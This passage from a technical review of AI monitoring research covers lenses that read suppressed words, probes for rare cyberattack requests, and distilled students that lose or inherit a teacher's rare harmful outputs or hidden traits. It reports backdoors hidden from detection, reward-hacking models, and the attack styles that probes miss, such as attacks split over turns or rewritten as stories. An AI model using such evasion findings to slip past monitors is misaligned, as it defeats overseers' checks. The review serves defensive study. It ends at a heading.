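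*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* gives a clearer measure of what a short list can miss. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They applied the logit lens at layer 32 and averaged each token's probability over the model's reply, leaving out words the model had said. For 35% of the models, the top token was the secret word on at least one of ten prompts. Keeping the top five tokens raised this to 75%. Some of the increase comes from having more guesses, but many of the secrets ranked just below the top token.

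Researchers can avoid a second cut-off if they already know which words to look for. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, finds each relevant word's rank in the whole vocabulary instead of checking whether it is in a short list. An auditor could also read the exact probability of "Sure" at every layer. But this requires a lens that is accurate on tail tokens, so a lens trained only on the top $k$ would not work.

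### Words that the model suppresses

The secret words were visible because the model represented them in its middle layers and then removed them from its output. Other studies have found similar patterns:

- *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are most common in the final layers.
- *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a 28-layer model not to say a certain word. When the model obeyed, the word's logit-lens probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell.
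- *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studied models that miscount the letters in a word. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, parts of the last two layers lowered the correct answer's probability by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points.

A harmful word could follow the same path, becoming likely in the model's middle layers and almost impossible by the last layer. Ideally, a warning system would detect the word in the middle layers, but a tuned lens may miss it there because it is trained to match the model's final output.

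Suppose a middle layer contains a signal for a secret word, strong enough to add 10 to the word's logit if it reached the output unchanged. If later layers always cancel the signal, the exact KL is lowest when the lens cancels it too. The lens would then accurately predict that the model won't say the word, but hide that the model had represented it. Training on the full vocabulary wouldn't help, because the target gives the word almost no probability.

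The lens learns to cancel a signal only if the model cancels that signal in the lens's training text. If the model does this only when keeping a secret or refusing a request, training on text without such cases doesn't teach the lens to do the same. The Pile consists mostly of ordinary documents, so a lens trained on it could still reveal some words that a chat model suppresses during a refusal. Retraining the lens on refusals would improve its predictions for them but might make it worse at revealing those words.

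Two results show that a lens trained to match the model's final output can still recover some information that the model later drops. Belrose and colleagues gave models example questions with wrong answers, which reduced the models' final accuracy on the next question to chance. The tuned lens still reached a calibrated accuracy of 0.40 to 0.45 at an earlier layer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from a random process with known probabilities. A tuned lens's predictions from the middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's own output was.

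These results concern correct answers and ordinary predictions. The studies of secret and forbidden words used the logit lens, so they don't show whether a tuned lens would have revealed those words. One test would be to train translators on a model before its safety training and use them on it afterwards. Belrose and colleagues used translators from LLaMA 13B on chats with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned for conversation, and found that they worked about as well as translators trained on Vicuna itself. But they measured average accuracy, which wouldn't show whether the older translators reveal more suppressed words.

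Lenses aren't always the best way to find a secret either. In the larger study *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that the logit lens consistently helped another model guess the secret, but it worked less well than writing the beginning of a confession and letting the model with the secret finish it.

### Reading causes instead of predictions

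The *Jacobian lens* avoids training on output probabilities altogether. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it measures how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations, and averages this effect over many texts:

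$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. Because the sum includes later positions, the lens can pick up a word that the model is preparing to use. The calculation involves no loss over the vocabulary, so training can't drop rare tokens, but someone who reads only a short list of the results can still miss them.

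Gurnee and colleagues argue that tuned lenses tend to skip intermediate steps because they pick up whatever best predicts the final answer. Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. The model may first represent "heart" and then "four". A tuned lens can get a lower loss by showing "four" as soon as the activation contains enough information to predict it. The Jacobian lens is more likely to show "heart" if the signal for that concept would affect the output.

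They also used the lens on models trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias". In one inclined to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Such warning signs might never appear in the output.

The Jacobian lens can still miss suppressed words. If later layers cancel a signal in every context, changing the signal has no effect on the output, so its average effect is zero. The lens also reads only single tokens, and many concepts take several. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), its readings are noisy in early layers and uninformative near the end. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were useful from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

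Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how well such lenses find *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original, and checked how highly the lenses ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour. When they decoded the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, the Jacobian lens ranked that word higher than the logit lens for backdoors that produced a fixed reply or a particular topic. The Jacobian lens didn't help with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, which is the case closest to E.

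They then trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on prompts without the trigger. The penalty pushed the revealing words far down the list, whether they compared activations or output probabilities. Decoding the change in the models' weights worked much better. With a refined version of the Jacobian lens, a revealing word was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. But an attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison, for example by reordering the model's internal units. No single method they tested worked against both kinds of evasion.

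## Do activation probes have the same problem?

An ordinary probe can't miss rare tokens because of training on part of the vocabulary, since it predicts a single label instead of a probability for every token. It can still miss rare behaviour for other reasons. Its training data may contain no labelled examples of the behaviour, and a threshold strict enough to avoid constant false alarms may miss many real cases.

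If $s = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$ is the probe's score and the label $y$ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, the loss is

$$L = -y\log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

A binary probe's loss has only two terms, so there is no vocabulary to truncate or sample. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested their shortcuts only on lenses, and no published study appears to have varied vocabulary sampling in probe training.

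### When the labels come from sampled outputs

Some probes predict what a model is about to do, and researchers label their training examples by letting the model continue and recording the outcome. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, uses 4 to 16 continuations to estimate how likely a partly finished solution is to succeed. That can work for a common outcome, but if a behaviour occurs in 1 in 10,000 continuations, sixteen random continuations would contain no example of it 99.8% of the time.

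If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 samples on average, a set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Estimating the rate to within 10% takes about a million samples. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) uses repeated sampling only to train a predictor, which then needs just one observed run. But if the behaviour never appears in the samples, the predictor has no positive examples to learn from.

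If the behaviour is a single token, such as E in the five-token example, sampling is unnecessary because one run of the model gives the token's exact probability $p$. This can replace the label $y$ as a *soft label*. The gradient on the probe's log-odds, $w \cdot h + c$, is $s - y$, which averages $s - p$ with sampled labels and equals $s - p$ every time with the soft label. Ten thousand prompts then provide 10,000 exact labels instead of about one positive. These labels also distinguish prompts that give E a probability of one in a million from those that give it one in a hundred. A developer can add up the probabilities of several openings, such as "Sure" and "Here", but a behaviour that takes a whole answer to recognise still requires sampling.

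Soft labels could also reintroduce a vocabulary shortcut. If the developer reads $p$ from a saved file that holds only the teacher's top $k$ tokens, E is missing, so its label becomes zero.

Even with exact labels, the training signal is weak when E is rare, because the upward pull on the probe's log-odds is at most $p$, the same limit that applies to a distilled student. An alternative is to train the probe to predict the log-odds of E directly, with a squared-error loss. A probe that underestimates E's probability by a factor of a thousand is then off by 6.9 in log-odds, however rare E is.

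### What happens when most negatives are thrown away?

Developers often have far more harmless examples than they need, so they keep all the harmful examples and only a small share of the harmless ones. Epidemiologists call this *case-control sampling* because they use it to compare people who have a rare disease (cases) with people who don't (controls).

Suppose we keep a fraction $a_1$ of the positives and $a_0$ of the negatives. If $\pi(h)$ is the true probability that an example with activation $h$ is positive, and $\pi_S(h)$ is the probability among the examples we kept, Bayes' rule gives

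$$\frac{\pi_S(h)}{1-\pi_S(h)} = \frac{a_1}{a_0} \cdot \frac{\pi(h)}{1-\pi(h)}$$

If the logistic model is right, the true log-odds are $w \cdot h + c$. Taking logarithms, the log-odds in the thinned data are

$$w \cdot h + c + \log\frac{a_1}{a_0}$$

The weights $w$ stay the same, and only the intercept changes. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) gives this derivation and corrects the fitted intercept by subtracting $\log(a_1/a_0)$ from it. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) adds that we can't recover the true intercept without knowing the sampling rates, and that the logistic function is the only one for which the weights stay the same.

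If we keep every positive and one in every 10,000 negatives, the shift is $\log 10{,}000 = 9.21$. A raw score of 0.5 means log-odds of zero. The correction lowers this to −9.21, or odds of about 1 in 10,000.

| Raw score | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 |

An auditor who read the raw score as a probability would therefore be badly misled. But the correction subtracts the same number from every example's log-odds, so it doesn't change how the examples rank. A developer who sets the alarm threshold by measuring false alarms on ordinary, unthinned traffic doesn't need the correction.

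Sampled softmax makes a similar adjustment to its logits, but it usually stays biased because it estimates its normalising sum from a few tokens. A probe's loss covers both of its classes, so it doesn't have to estimate this sum.

Throwing away negatives also loses surprisingly little accuracy. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars between pairs of countries, where 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations were positive. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases, which can save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data. An example gives the most information about the weights when its probability is near 0.5, and in rare-event data the positives are usually closer to 0.5 than the negatives. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) likewise finds that the amount of information depends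 on the number of positives, not the total number of observations. But King and Zeng warn that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events, even with thousands of observations.

### When does the correction fail?

The derivation assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the activation. Fithian and Hastie use an invented disease to show what can happen when the true log-odds aren't linear. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the model has only one coefficient for oatmeal. That coefficient is 1.4 when the model is fitted to the whole population, which makes oatmeal look harmful, and −0.83 when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people, which makes oatmeal look protective.

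This happens because logistic regression fits probabilities, and in the whole population only people with a family history have a probability large enough to affect the fit. Removing some of the healthy people raises everyone's apparent risk, so the other 90% start to affect the fit too. Changing the intercept can't fix this, because the coefficient is also different. A linear probe could go wrong in the same way if a direction in the activations is associated with harm in some contexts and safety in others.

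The correction also fails if the chance of keeping an example depends on more than its label. King and Zeng describe a comparison of liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients are all people who seek medical care, so seeking care can look like a cause of cancer. A probe has this problem if its positives are attacks written by another model and its negatives are real conversations, since it may learn to detect the writing style. Synthetic attacks also have no known sampling rate, so there is no correct number to subtract.

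Keeping more of the difficult negatives, such as innocent security questions that resemble attacks, makes the shift vary from one example to another. Fithian and Hastie use a rough first model to find examples whose labels it predicts poorly, keep those more often, and account for the varying rates. If the logistic model and the first model are both right, the variance of the estimates is only twice what the full data would give, even when the sample is a tiny fraction of the data.

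### Can a probe learn from a handful of positives?

Training on fewer negatives is less attractive when there are very few positives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers). For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

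The extra negatives didn't help the probes generalise. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with the extra negatives. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge, so a probe might need many more examples to detect a subtle kind of misbehaviour.

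### How well do probes work on rare attacks?

The most detailed public figures come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are rare, they chose thresholds by counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The table compares the probe they selected for further study with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

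| Test | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Innocent security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Innocent security conversations | 11.48% | 8.20% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
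| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all the tokens, and a short request barely affects an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The selected probe instead takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens. It handled long prompts well although its training data contained only short ones. But it missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks.

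A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a short attack and the rest are short ordinary prompts. Out of a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 ordinary prompts, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

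Developers can partly avoid this problem by using the probe only to decide which prompts need a closer look. Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower overall error than with the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

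*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reflection AI probe that reads the activations of a 501-billion-parameter model and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages, giving harmful and harmless ones equal weight. This shifts the intercept much as thinning does, so the probe's scores are not probabilities of harm in real traffic. The researchers set the thresholds on separate data, aiming to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations.

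The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the main test and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. It did worse on short, isolated requests, which differ from the long conversations in its training data. It caught 78.7% of the harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of the harmless ones. With a stricter threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 67.6% of these harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones.

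These tests measure performance on rare attacks only indirectly, because 45% of the conversations in the main test contained something harmful. They also concern harmful requests and assistance, and don't test whether a probe can detect that a refusing model assigns E a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Why a good ranking isn't enough

Most probe studies report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, so it can stay high while a probe's alarm becomes useless.

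Updating the model can cause this. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and left the probe unchanged. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but harmless prompts cross the threshold, as they would after an uncorrected change in the intercept. In the first nine comparisons, using stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold returned the false-positive rate to its target without new labels.

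A threshold can also fail without an update. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether probes could predict when an AI agent would obey a prompt injection. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one of the agent's ten attempts was unsafe. With so few cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 8%. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%.

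The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated attempts. If each of ten safe attempts has an independent 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

Gao also calculates how many harmless cases a developer needs to set a threshold with confidence. If the developer sets it at the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, the chance of a false-positive rate above $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident of a rate below 5%, the developer needs 59 cases. By the same formula, a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases and one below 0.01% about 30,000. However many cases the developer uses, the formula doesn't measure how many attacks the probe will catch.

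## Do distilled models lose or inherit their teacher's rare harmful outputs?

A student can lose harmful outputs that its teacher produces only rarely, so that tests on the student understate the teacher's risk. It can also inherit a harmful trait that nobody could see in its training text. There is some evidence for both, but researchers have hardly tested how training on part of the vocabulary affects either. In most experiments, the student's size, starting weights, training text or lack of safety training could also explain the result.

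### What do studies of top-k and sampled targets measure?

The main studies of these shortcuts report loss, calibration and general benchmarks. Dasgupta and colleagues also measure how far the student diverges from its teacher, and Anshumann and colleagues also test *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one checks them. No published study appears to compare how often otherwise identical students give harmful answers after training on full, top-k and sampled targets.

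The existing measures are poor substitutes. Anshumann and colleagues trained one student on only the top 12 tokens from Llama 3 8B and another on the whole vocabulary. The first had 73.0% of its proposed tokens accepted, and the second had 73.4%. The acceptance rate hardly reflected the first student's overconfidence in the likely tokens, and losing a token like E would change it far less.

### Training on text that the teacher wrote

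Many developers distil a model without using its probabilities, by training the student with ordinary cross-entropy on text the teacher generates. This text is a sampled target with one draw per position, so it is very noisy. It is unbiased only if the developers sample at a temperature of 1 and don't filter the text. If the teacher generates one answer to each of 3,000 dangerous requests and gives E a probability of 0.0001 each time, there is a 74% chance that E never appears in the training text.

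Developers often introduce a bias in addition to this noise. If they filter out harmful answers, E's target becomes zero. If they lower the teacher's temperature to 0.8 to get cleaner text, E's probability in the five-token example falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 80,000.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured how lowering the teacher's temperature affects the student's coverage. They treated a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model as the true source of language, trained a 360-million-parameter teacher on its text, and then trained 135-million-parameter students on text the teacher generated at different temperatures. *Precision* is the average log-probability that the largest model assigns to the student's text, and *recall* is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the largest model's text. For both, values closer to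 zero are better.

| Source of the student's training text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher, temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher, temperature 1 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Largest model | −5.60 | −4.01 |

The students were all the same size and each trained on 10 million sequences, so neither size nor the amount of data explains the differences. Most of the lost coverage came from lowering the temperature. Training on the teacher's text instead of the largest model's lowered recall by 0.03, and reducing the temperature from 1 to 0.8 lowered it by another 0.30. Cha and Cho didn't test safety or measure rare tokens separately.

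A lower temperature makes the teacher's likely choices more likely, which doesn't necessarily make a student safer. The student will tend to refuse more reliably than the teacher in contexts where the teacher usually refuses, but it will also tend to comply more often where the teacher usually complies.

Repeated distillation can remove rare outputs permanently. Suppose each model in a series learns the exact frequencies in 10,000 replies from the previous one. An output that starts at 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and an 84% chance of having disappeared after ten. Its average frequency across many such series stays at 1 in 10,000, because in the few where it survives, it is on average about six times as common as it was at the start. Real models don't learn exact frequencies and never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but the frequencies of their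 rare outputs drift in the same way.

Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known as *model collapse* in 2024, after finding that repeated training on generated text made the tails of the original distribution disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that models avoid collapse if developers add the generated text to the original data instead of replacing it. Keeping the original data helps preserve its rare facts and words, but it wouldn't preserve E, because human text doesn't record how likely the teacher is to start a harmful answer.

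### Are distilled models less safe than their teachers?

Some students end up less safe than their teachers, but the usual comparisons don't show why. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to help them resist jailbreaks. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for one student, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama 3 8B. All three rates were higher than o1-mini's, so tests on these students would have overstated the teacher's risk.

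The comparison is between the same model before and after training, so each student's size stays fixed. But it doesn't show how much of the change comes from what the students learned from o1-mini and how much from the general tendency of fine-tuning to weaken earlier safety training. Missing rare tokens probably didn't cause the largest increase, since an answer that appears in a fifth of tests isn't rare.

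*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models before and after distillation. The distilled versions were generally worse at refusing risky questions. Some gave fewer harmful answers, while the distilled Qwen2.5 14B and 32B gave more. The paper doesn't compare the students with their teacher, so the results don't show whether they inherited these changes.

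In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 6,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and changed only the loss between runs. The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. Losses that compare the two models one token at a time moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's for both kinds of request. A loss that compares whole answers made the student refuse nearly everything. The same problem appeared when they distilled a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one.

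Their explanation is that the whole-answer loss favours openings after which the two models already agree. They prove that at each position its gradient is the same as that of a token-by-token reverse KL with an altered teacher:

$$\bar p(v) \propto p(v)\,e^{-R(v)}$$

Here $R(v)$ is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over the text that follows token $v$. Refusals are short and formulaic, so $R(v)$ is small when $v$ opens a refusal. Helpful answers are longer and more varied, so the two distributions can differ more.

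This could also hide harmful answers. In the five-token example, suppose $R$ is 1 after each of A to D and 6 after E. The student would then train towards a probability of about 0.0000007 for E, roughly 150 times too low, until it had learned to continue E as the teacher does. The effect would occur even if the teacher's full distribution were available. This is a prediction from Strauss and colleagues' formula, as they measured refusal rates rather than rare harmful answers.

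Strauss and colleagues also confirmed that the reverse KL is slow to teach tokens to which the student assigns low probability. They tested a student model that predated certain Python programming interfaces, using prompts where it initially gave the first token of the correct interface name a probability of at most 0.001. With the forward KL, the student soon named the correct interface as often as its teacher did. With the reverse KL, it learned much more slowly, although both losses covered the whole vocabulary.

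They also prove that the forward KL needs at most on the order of $\log(1/q)$ steps, where $q$ is the student's starting probability for the token, while the minimum for the reverse KL grows roughly as a power of $1/q$. But with 150,000 tokens the exponent is only about 0.08, so the proof guarantees a large gap only when $q$ is extremely small, and the experiment is better evidence for realistic probabilities.

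A student also doesn't have to copy everything its teacher does. *SafeSteer* (2026) trained students from a teacher whose activations were steered towards refusal. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the students did not refuse too often. This held for four base models.

Standard safety tests may not detect changes in rare answers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a student distilled from a teacher whose pretraining included safety training. Before distillation, the student answered a request for tools to scrape email addresses. After 250 steps it began with a refusal but still gave information about the tools, and after 500 steps it simply refused. These answers were generated with greedy decoding, so they show that the student had come to refuse by default, but not how often it would still comply under random sampling. In Angell and colleagues' tests,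 for example, Llama-3.1-8B rarely gave harmful answers with greedy decoding but gave at least one to most questions across thousands of random samples.

### Can a student inherit a trait that isn't in the text?

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

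1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often ends up naming cats more than it did before. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that this is a safety concern because a student could inherit a misaligned teacher's behaviour even if the training text contains no misaligned outputs.

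Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, training the student to match it on any text tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the alteration. This can also change the student's other behaviours.

Shared starting weights make the effect much stronger, but they aren't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on an unaltered model's numbers. The table shows in how many training runs the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical increase in those runs.

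| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row exceeds what chance would produce. It includes 5,010 runs that beat every control, while random relabelling of students and controls produced more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise found much weaker transfer between different models. It also describes a possible defence that limits how far training can move the student's activations along a direction associated with the trait. This greatly reduced transfer without harming task performance.

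Transfer from teacher to student can weaken or vanish when the training method or system prompt changes. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Transfer was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights instead. In one set of runs, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt. An auditor who tested the student with a different system prompt could miss the trait.

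Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA. The two studies used different models and training settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers steer a teacher away from refusing and have it answer only harmless prompts. They train students on those answers, test the students on 100 harmful requests, and compare the rise in the students' rate of unsafe answers with the rise in the teacher's. They keep the prompts the same and vary only the steering.

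*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more teacher-written data can make a hidden trait easier to detect in the student. We would expect this if the trait showed up as small shifts in the teacher's probabilities, since more samples reveal smaller shifts. The researchers counted unsafe answers to 300 prompts and also measured the probabilities of a set of short refusals and a set of short openings that don't refuse. The probability measurements could detect a change in E without thousands of samples, if E was included.

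### Do unlikely tokens carry the trait?

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) suggests that subliminal learning works through pairs of *entangled tokens*. Because some tokens' output vectors overlap, raising the probability of "owl" might also raise that of "087". A teacher that favors owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" more often would become slightly more likely to say "owl".

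Such a shift is tiny at any one position, but the training data contain around 30,000 numbers, which may be enough to reveal it. Zur and colleagues found that an animal's entangled numbers usually appeared more often in text from a teacher that preferred the animal. They also raised Qwen2.5 7B's preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training, by telling it in a prompt that it loved the number 23. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for the original training method.

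They then tested whether removing unlikely tokens would block the trait. They prevented GPT-4.1 nano from choosing any token with a probability below 5% when it wrote the numbers, and the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. This cut-off is severe because a model continuing a list of random numbers may spread its probability over hundreds of them. Unlikely tokens seem to carry part of the signal, but excluding them didn't remove it entirely.

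A preference can transfer to the student even without samples from the tail. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best with greedy decoding, where the teacher always writes its most likely token, but a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suspect that the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at *divergent tokens*, the positions where its preference changes which number it writes. Greedy decoding will always include a new number if the preference makes it clearly the most likely, but will hide most of the change if the preference spreads probability over several numbers.

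Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone could produce the effect. They replaced every number in an unaltered model's text with a random draw from the biased teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order. Pythia students trained on this text still showed 40–92% of the original effect, while OLMo students with a billion parameters showed only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger, instruction-tuned models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the importance of frequencies seems to vary between models.

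*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four possible meanings of "entanglement" between an animal and a number. Their probabilities may rise together, their output vectors may be similar, the animal may be readable from an intermediate activation, or that activation may cause the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others, so researchers need to be clear about which they mean. In two Qwen models, one apparent result disappeared when the paper compared only numbers with the same token count.

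*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) provides causal evidence for the role of output vectors. After training a student on a teacher's probabilities for noise, the researchers replaced the output vector of the token representing the trait. When the replacement didn't overlap with the vectors of related tokens, the trait didn't appear. Across 27 replacement vectors, more overlap generally meant a larger increase in the trait token's logit. In the usual experiment with number sequences, entanglement contributed but was not the main cause. A top-k loss could therefore pass on a trait even if it left out the trait's own token.

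### Does a top-k loss keep the trait out?

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of how truncation affects inherited traits. They fine-tuned a Pythia teacher on about 8,000 artificial documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears. A 160-million-parameter student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. They discarded any continuation that mentioned an animal, so the student could learn about bears only from the teacher's probabilities.

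They varied how many of the teacher's most likely tokens the loss included, from one to all 50,304 in the vocabulary. The student's softmax always covered every token. They also trained control students for each setting, using a teacher trained on similar documents without animals. This kept model size, starting weights, source of text and amount of training the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of truncation unusually well.

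The preference transferred despite truncation at every reported value of $k$, and most strongly when the loss included only 5 to 30 tokens. The reported results exclude $k = 1$, where training had badly damaged the students' ability to predict text. The preference probably survived because bear-related tokens were often among the teacher's most likely tokens. The teacher ranked them in its top ten more than 100 times as often as the original model did. This type of top-k loss also inflates the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which may be why a small $k$ strengthened the effect.

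To see how much of the preference came from animal words, they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss with $k = 10$. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above the level of the controls. When the student was a larger Pythia model with 410 million parameters, almost no transfer remained. Some related words may still have been in the loss, so the remaining effect in the smaller student may not have come from unrelated tokens.

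A preference for bears differs from a rare harmful answer because the teacher's training made bear words fairly likely in many contexts. E might never be among the top-k tokens after a dangerous request. But a teacher with a general tendency to comply could show it in less dangerous contexts, where "Sure" is among the most likely tokens. A top-k student could learn the tendency there and still give E the wrong probability after a dangerous request. In that case, neither filtering the training text nor truncating the probabilities would keep the trait out, and the student still couldn't be used to reliably estimate how often the teacher complies.

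### Distilling a model after unlearning

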